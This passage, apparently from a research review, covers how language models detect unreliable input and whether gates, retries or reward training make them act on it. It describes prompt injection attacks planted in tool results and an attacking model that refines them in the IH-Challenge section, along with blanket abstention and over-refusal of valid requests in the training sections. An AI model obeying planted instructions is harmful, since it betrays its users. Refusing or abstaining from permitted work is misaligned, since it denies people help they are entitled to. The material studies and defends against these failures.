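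Qwen's results are the better evidence of a monitoring-control gap. Its hidden states distinguished the two kinds of question, and its direct answers about the premise did so to some extent (0.64), but its challenges did not. Llama's challenges already followed the distinction slightly. Judging by the rates, when Llama always received the instruction, it contested about 80% of the questions the probe would have selected and 58% of the others. The gate shows that, for both models, the information in the hidden states was useful for choosing which premises to contest. Finding out whether the model's own computation uses that information would require changing the signal itself, as the intervention experiments showed.

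### Separate limits for two kinds of mistake

Wagner argues that a single confidence threshold can't control both wrong answers to answerable questions and attempts to answer unanswerable ones. On SelfAware, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but barely separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones (0.54 to 0.67).

The proposed gate therefore lets an answer through only if

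answerability ≥ τ_A and confidence ≥ τ_C,

where the first score comes from a probe and τ_A and τ_C are two thresholds. Each mistake has its own risk budget. The model may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable ones it would get wrong. Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions and checked them on another, using a statistical upper bound instead of the raw rate. Llama, for example, answered none of 41 unanswerable questions in the check, which gave an upper bound of 7%, and 3 of the 18 it would get wrong, which gave 38%. It therefore met both budgets.

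On a third set, this gate let through 12 of Llama's 16 correct answers, while a confidence threshold alone let through 5. A classifier that merged the two scores into one let through 13, but separate thresholds let an operator see which score blocked an answer and adjust the two risks independently.

The gate met both budgets on only two of the five models. The paper says that no other policy met them on the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, but its results show that a threshold on answerability alone also did, though it let through 6 of 17 correct answers compared with the gate's 8. The budget for wrong answers is very loose, and no model passed with a tighter one, partly because the checks included only 18 to 23 questions that the model would get wrong.

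### Retrying when the model is unsure

Some gates use only what a model writes about itself. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) built such a gate around Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. They called it a metacognitive harness, after the theory of Nelson and Narens.

Before solving a problem, the model quickly rates from 0 to 1 whether it feels it knows the answer, without doing any calculation. It then solves the problem, scores its confidence in the answer, and gives a reason. A small classifier, fitted beforehand to 100 other problems, uses the two scores to decide whether to accept the answer or try again. On a retry, the model receives its earlier answers, scores and reasons, and an instruction to use a different method. It doesn't receive its earlier working, which might lead it to repeat a mistake.

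If there are several attempts, a model reads them in random order in a separate call and picks one. It doesn't receive the confidence scores, because they hardly vary between attempts at the same problem. Their typical spread was 0.05 within a problem and 0.27 across problems, so they can show which problems need more work but not which attempt is right.

Cao and colleagues tested the harness on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning.

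| Method | Accuracy (%) | Attempts per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3 | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Model criticizes and revises its answer | 52.4 | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, then a model gives a final answer | 53.7 | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9 | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness was more accurate than always making four attempts and cost about half as much. But the methods also differ in what the model receives on a retry and in how the final answer is chosen, so the confidence scores may not explain the whole difference.

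A test on 100 problems isolated the scores' contribution by comparing the harness with random retries that used the same average number of attempts. Accuracy was 44.0% with one attempt, 45.7% with random retries and 47.0% with the harness. Random retries therefore achieved more than half of the gain without using the scores, and the sample is far too small to distinguish 45.7% from 47.0%.

The paper's title also claims more than the experiment can show. Nine models gave scores that generally predicted whether they were right, but they did not consistently reason for longer when they were less sure. The researchers take this as a failure of control. However, a model that has no idea how to start may have little to write, and a model making one attempt can't start again with a fresh context. The harness gave Sonnet an option it had lacked. A closer test of control would let the model choose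 whether to retry and would record when it did.

Few models may be suited to this kind of gate. Of the nine tested, only Sonnet 4.6 gave scores that passed all six of the researchers' checks for ranking answers and matching actual accuracy. Most of the others could rank their answers, but their scores were far from their actual accuracy, an error the fitted classifier can often correct. Retries also helped mainly where Sonnet's initial confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the problems with the lowest confidence and fell from 67% to 64% on those with the highest. These scores, too, rate only the model's own answers, not documents it has been given.

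### Supplying the doubt from outside

A harness that relies on a model to state doubt can't help with errors where the model's stated confidence stays high. This was the case for nearly all the errors that the small models made in Theron's math experiment. Their stated confidence that the solution was on track fell by at least 10 points at only 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. But when Theron replaced the stated confidence with 10%, the models corrected more of their mistakes.

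The effect was usually larger when the prompt also included an instruction to recheck the work after a low rating. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in the right answer with this instruction, and the percentage of a monitor's flags that would have to be correct for the method to break even.

| Model | Wrong step, "95%" | Wrong step, "10%" | Sound step, "95%" | Sound step, "10%" | Correct flags needed |
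|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 38.0 | 89.8 | 84.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6 | 32.5 | 76.2 | 53.4 | 58.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9 | 9.4 | 69.3 | 58.3 | 81.4 |
| Phi-4 | 3.5 | 38.5 | 90.3 | 81.2 | 20.5 |

A monitor that is wrong about two flags in three would therefore still help Qwen and Phi-4 but make Llama and Mistral worse. Phi-4's figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 25 wrong steps and 18 sound ones.

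The low number contains no information about what went wrong, but in every model except Mistral it worked almost as well as a sentence saying that the step contained an error. The models seem to respond by searching for a mistake, whether or not there is one. Llama used words such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92.3% of its continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a sound one. It thus responded to inserted doubt as indiscriminately as Qwen responded to Wagner's instruction to challenge premises. In both cases, something outside the model has to distinguish faulty input from sound input.

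A single word can have a similar effect. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 open models the same wrong answer either in the user's message or as the start of their own response. On average, they reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own response. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. The models could correct the same error when it came from the user, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the difference.

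Words like "wait" and "however" are rare in the data used to train ordinary chat models. The typical example contained none in five such datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets of responses from reasoning models. Tsui suggests that chat models rarely correct themselves because they have seen so few examples of self-correction. The result may not carry over fully to a model's natural mistakes. When Tsui presented models with their own uncorrected errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, even though the errors now appeared to come from the user. The blind-spot measure also covers only wrong answers, so it can't show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right one.

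### What a gate costs

A gate set for strong protection also blocks many sound questions. Wagner set one gate to keep the share of false-premise questions that models answered below 15%. It passed this check on four of the five models. On new questions, those four answered only 7% to 9% of the false-premise questions, but also only 9% to 25% of the sound ones.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Theron calculates that if a monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, a solution with five sound steps before its first error has a 0.95⁵ = 77% chance of reaching that error without a false alarm.

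A gate that works on one kind of question may also fail on another. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a selector to judge Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions and withhold the doubtful ones. They compared it with a filter based on the untrained model's own judgment of whether each answer was true. The selector let through more answers (30.9% instead of 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23.0%). On a second set of questions, the selector still did better than the filter, but it scored worse than giving no answers under a rule that penalized errors.

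Methods that read a model's activations also require access that companies using a closed model through an online service usually don't have. An observer model like the one Rathmayr and colleagues used doesn't need this access, but it requires running a second model on every answer.

Activations may also add little to a good combination of other signals. Li, Ma and Wang (*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026) predicted errors in two models' answers to cybersecurity questions from the text of the prompt and answer, the token scores, and the agreement between repeated answers. When the models had to recall identifiers, these signals were already almost perfect, and adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.002 and 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, adding them raised it by 0.029 and 0.060. Wagner compared the output signals one at a time, so a combination of them might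 come closer to the probe's performance on false premises too.

Correctly detecting a false premise doesn't help much if the model can't correct it. Wagner used another language model to compare the models' challenges with CREPE's reference corrections. When Llama always received the instruction, only 53% of its explicit challenges to false premises matched the reference. If the same share applied with the gate, Llama would explicitly and correctly challenge about 22% of the false premises. Some of the challenges that didn't match may have been right but worded differently, while others replaced one false claim with another.

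The same limit appeared when the error was in the material the model was working from. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, put a wrong intermediate result into the earlier turns of arithmetic conversations. Probes detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model setups. The researchers then tried three responses to the probe's alarms on 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B:

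- An instruction to recheck the work changed no outcomes.
- Regenerating the previous step rescued 21 answers but broke 16.
- Sampling four continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score rescued 4 answers and broke 1. Goel and colleagues put the computing cost of this method at about ten times the normal amount.

The alarms could do little to improve accuracy, because most wrong answers must have had causes other than the planted errors. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even when the earlier steps were correct, and the planted errors lowered this by just 4 to 8 percentage points.

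A gate can trigger a simpler response that doesn't depend on the model's ability to correct an error, such as asking the user where a claim came from or passing the question to a person. The user or reviewer would still have to deal with false alarms. At the threshold in Wagner's test with Llama, these would include at least 14% of the sound questions, because the model contested that many after the probe had flagged them.

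## Attempts to train models to act on what they detect

A gate has to run alongside the model whenever the model is used. Training could instead teach the model itself to act on what it detects. In reinforcement learning, what the model learns depends on which responses receive different rewards.

### What the reward has to distinguish

Suppose a model works through many documents, half sound and half unreliable. For each document, it either voices doubt or says nothing, then either proceeds with the task or holds back by declining, checking or asking. The table gives the average reward per document for four kinds of behavior, with a different scoring rule in each column. "Accurate doubt" means voicing doubt about unreliable documents and not about sound ones. "Right action" means holding back from unreliable documents and proceeding with sound ones.

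| Behavior | Point for holding back | Point for accurate doubt | Point for the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never doubts, always proceeds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always doubts, always holds back | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doubts only unreliable documents, always proceeds | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Doubts only unreliable documents, holds back only from those | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Giving a point for holding back teaches the model blanket caution, which scores twice as high as the coupled behavior in the last row. If the point is for accurate doubt, a model that names every problem and proceeds anyway still gets full marks, so training could improve monitoring without narrowing the monitoring-control gap. Coupled behavior scores higher than the other three only when the point is for the right action.

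That lead depends on having reliable documents in the training set. If every document is unreliable, a model that always holds back acts correctly every time and scores as well as one that acts on what it detects. The rule also doesn't reward telling the user about the problem.

### Acting on a stated strategy

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied a gap between models' written reasoning and their actions. They did not test how models handle unreliable input. In each game, a model presses one of several buttons on each of 50 turns. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, so the model has to divide its turns between buttons that have given high rewards and buttons it has rarely tried.

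They told Gemma 2 27B to follow a standard strategy that gives each button the score

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. An untried button has an infinite score, so the strategy tries every button once before it returns to any. The model had to write out the strategy, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest one. In 87% of its rationales, the highest score belonged to the right button. Yet the paper reports that after a correct rationale the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction puts this at 64%).

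The published example suggests that some of these errors happened before the model chose an action, when it compared the scores. Gemma gave the untried buttons infinite scores, but then wrote that green had the highest score, at about 1.47, and pressed green.

The researchers then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions on the rewards from the games. Training narrowed the gap between the reward each model earned and the reward from always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the smaller model tried 12% more of them. It also became less likely to press the button that appeared most often in its history. When the history repeated a button up to ten times, the share of these choices fell from 70% to 35%, though it stayed high after many repetitions. Giving the model an extra point for each untried button increased exploration more, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to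 70%.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, but they report that gap only for the untrained 27-billion-parameter model. The trained models played better, but this doesn't show that they follow their reasoning more closely. In a further test, models trained to imitate the strategy's choices did about as well as the strategy itself even when they wrote no reasoning, so a model can evidently learn the right actions without stating a judgment first.

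### Training models to abstain

Rewards for abstaining mostly teach a model when to withhold its own answers. As in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments, the payoffs determine the best confidence threshold for answering. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and "I don't know" earns r, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions with retrieved documents and varied this reward. The table gives the results on test questions as percentages.

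| Reward for abstaining | Best criterion | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

When abstaining was penalized as much as an error, the model almost stopped abstaining. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points. About 63% of the additional withheld answers would have been right, which fits a rise in the confidence required to answer from 50% to 75%. The calculation is approximate because the results for each reward come from a separately trained model, but it suggests that training moved this threshold roughly as the payoffs imply. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports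 that the size of the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

The model trained with a reward of 0 also made fewer errors on three other sets of factual questions. On school math problems, which were not in its training data, it abstained 2.7% of the time and its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. An older method fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the math problems and solved only 2.4%, showing a blanket caution that the tests on factual questions had not revealed.

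Wei and colleagues scored the answers but did not separately measure whether the model had noticed a problem. The results therefore don't show whether the model abstained because it distrusted a retrieved document or because it found no answer.

Stating the payoffs in the prompt did not have the same effect as training on them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that the leading models of the time typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. They rarely abstained even when an error lost them 100 points. At that penalty, with one point per correct answer, a model that always answers and is wrong 10% of the time would average 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points, compared with 0 for always abstaining. Training a small Qwen model on logic puzzles with penalties for errors made it abstain selectively, and higher penalties made the answers it gave more accurate.

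These rewards depend on whether the answer is correct, so they train detection and action together. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) instead uses a reward based on how far the model's own sampled answers agree in meaning. This comes closer to rewarding the model for acting on what it detects, because the right action depends on the model's own uncertainty. But a false document can make all the samples agree, and this kind of reward could then encourage the model to repeat the falsehood. Zhou and colleagues found that misleading passages often left models as confident as before, or more so.

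### When training ends in constant abstention

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that a reasonable reward can still produce a model that always holds back. They gave 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback, such as abstaining. The average reward is then

p_S + c·p_F,

where p_S and p_F are the probabilities of success and fallback. With c = 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to abstain on every training problem.

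Standard training reinforces an outcome in proportion to how often it occurs, so a model that nearly always falls back gets almost no push toward success. Take a simplified model with one adjustable score for each outcome. If p_S is 0.001 and the rest is fallback, the push on the score for success is about 0.0006. The researchers therefore maximized

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

instead, where p_E is the probability of an error. The logarithm falls steeply as p_S approaches 0, which makes the push about 0.6, a thousand times stronger. The model must still succeed in at least one sampled attempt, or there is no success to reinforce.

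The new objective also changes which behavior is best. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability q when it tries. If q is at least c, always trying is best under both objectives. If q is below c, never trying maximizes the average reward, whereas trying with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q) maximizes the new objective. For c = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the model should try a quarter of the time under the new objective, which makes training more reliable but leads to some avoidable errors.

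The training worked well on competition math. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 79.1% of problems wrong when instructed always to attempt an answer, and 8.9% when instructed to be careful and avoid guessing. Its success rate was only 3.1 points lower with the cautious instruction. It solved at most 20.9% of the problems when it had to attempt them all, so it must have declined at least 73% when told to be careful. The researchers had trained the model with these same instructions, each paired with its own value of c, so the results don't show how cautious it would be without them.

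The caution carried over to the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench. The F1 score, which counts both missed and unnecessary abstentions, rose from 0.47 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.68 with the most careful one. In Minesweeper, where a model can fall back on making only safe moves, training another model with c = 0.5 raised the share of completed games from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the share that hit a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues quote reasoning from the math model that includes a statement of low confidence followed by an abstention, but they don't report how often such statements were followed by an answer.

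### The cost of including more defective problems

Tong and colleagues used a reward that depended on how the model handled a missing premise. The model received 1 for asking for the missing fact, 0.6 for giving a formula with the unknown left in it, and 0.3 for declining to answer. It received −0.3 for stating an assumption and answering, and −1 for silently inventing the fact. The other training problems were solvable, and the model was rewarded for answering them correctly. The table shows how Qwen3-8B's scores changed with the share of defective problems in a short training run.

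| Share with a missing premise | Score on missing premises | School math (%) | Competition math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1 | 52.6 |

Going from 30% to 50% raised the score on missing premises by 9 points and lowered the scores on both kinds of ordinary math by about 8. In a longer run with 30%, the model scored 51.7 on missing premises and 91.5% on school math, so more training recovered much of the difference.

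The method used to make the defective problems also mattered. With the same amount of data, training on problems made by another method, which removes one step in a chain of dependencies, led to a score of only 15.4. The test problems came from the same generator as the researchers' own training data, which may have given that data an advantage. But their model also scored 51.5 and 46.9 on two sets of unanswerable problems from other groups, compared with about 9 after training on solvable problems alone. It is again unclear from these scores whether detection or action improved.

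### Learning to discard a bad draft

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, looked separately at cases where the model had detected the error. They gave models a wrong draft solution and told them to check it before solving the problem. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse with the draft than without it, even when it had explicitly judged the draft incorrect. This differs from paying a distrusted notice, because the model tries to replace the draft but is still influenced by it. In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the draft than the solutions they wrote without seeing it.

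The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 wrong drafts and 40,000 correct ones. In the training examples, each wrong draft was followed by a rejection and a solution that the model had written without seeing any draft. Each correct draft was followed by a confirmation and the draft's own answer. The table shows accuracy in percent on four sets of competition problems.

| Problem set | No draft, untrained | Wrong draft, untrained | Wrong draft, trained | Draft judged wrong, untrained | Draft judged wrong, trained |
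|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 28.5 | 52.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 43.3 | 38.7 |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 33.9 | 45.3 |

The last two columns cover only responses in which the model had judged the draft wrong. On three of the four sets, the trained model did better in these cases, which is the most direct evidence here that training can improve what a model does after it detects a problem. But each set has only 10 to 21 problems, and the model may have rejected different drafts before and after training, so some of the improvement could come from easier cases. The trained model also did notably worse than the original when the draft was correct, although half of the training examples had taught it to reuse correct drafts.

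### Deciding how far to trust a document

When a model detects that a draft is wrong, it makes sense to start again. With a retrieved document, the model may detect only that the document contradicts its own memory. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that this conflict was equally strong whether or not the model's memory was right, so its strength couldn't be used to decide which source to trust.

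Whether a model should trust a document over its own memory depends on how reliable documents usually are. Suppose a model's memory is right on 70% of questions, the two sources err independently, and exactly one of them is right whenever they conflict. If 90% of documents are right, the document is right in 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%, of conflicts. If only half of documents are right, the document is right in 0.15/(0.15 + 0.35), or 30%, of conflicts. A model that learned to side with documents in the first setting would therefore be wrong in most conflicts in the second. To account for this, the paper's benchmark tests each question with a right context, a wrong one, both, or neither.

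*Parameters vs. Context* (2026) fine-tunes models on transcripts of debates between several agents to teach them to use reliable passages, resist misleading ones and otherwise rely on memory. It reports better resistance to misleading passages, but its training objective scores the answer, not a judgment of the passage. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to discourage models from settling on an answer too early. It reports that the trained models mentioned misleading content more openly in their reasoning, but a model could do that and still follow the content as often as before.

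### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to follow a ranking of sources that puts system instructions first and tool results last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini in *IH-Challenge*. The tasks, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, were easy to follow and could be checked with a short program. An attacking model wrote conflicting messages from a lower-ranked source, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. In other tasks, GPT-5-Mini failed if it refused a harmless request that only looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the instructions called "not confidential".

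After training, average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Resistance to instructions planted in tool results, measured on a set not used in training, rose from 44% to 100%. People who could keep revising their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. Science and math scores barely changed, but the model's win rate against the older o1 in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

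The researchers also trained a version without the harmless requests. It resisted slightly more attacks (95.7%) and had a higher safety score, but its helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses reliable input in training. About 7,000 of its 10,000 initial training examples contain no conflict, and a later stage adds 2,000 harmless pairs to prevent needless refusals.

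Training a model to ignore planted commands rewards it for doing so whether or not it recognized an attack. This training offers little protection against false data that contain no command.

### What a training test needs

A test of whether training has connected detection to action should use tools that were absent from training. If training used payments and web forms, the test could use database edits and emails. A model that passes a test with the original tools may have learned only to avoid the payment function, without learning to act on its doubts. Liu and colleagues say it is unresolved whether metacognitive skills in language models are general or specific to a task, so success with one tool is weak evidence of success with another.

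Each unreliable document also needs a sound counterpart with the same request, tone and urgency. After Shan Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini to reject illogical drug requests, it also refused a quarter of a small set of valid ones. Details that carry no information should vary as well. In Nik Khah's game, when nothing had changed, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on honest sources differed by 35 points depending on which of two rounds the verified result came from, which should have made no difference. A reward based on a narrow set of examples could strengthen a model's reliance on such accidental cues.

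A test of whether a model acts on what it detects shouldn't ask for a judgment before the action. Kanaan and colleagues trained a Llama model to decline false notices, but it still carried out 71% of attacks when the test left out the rating question. A researcher can record the action first, then check for detection by asking about the document in a separate copy of the conversation or by using a probe.

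Measuring detection before and after training would show whether the model had become better at detecting unreliable documents or at using what it detects. Suppose a model relies on 20% of the unreliable documents it flags and 90% of those it misses. If it flags 40 of 100, it relies on 8 + 54 = 62. If training raises the number it flags to 90, it relies on only 18 + 9 = 27, even though it still relies on 20% of the documents it flags. If training instead makes the model reject every document it flags but leaves detection at 40, the monitoring-control gap closes completely, but the model still relies on 54 unreliable documents, twice as many as the model with better detection.
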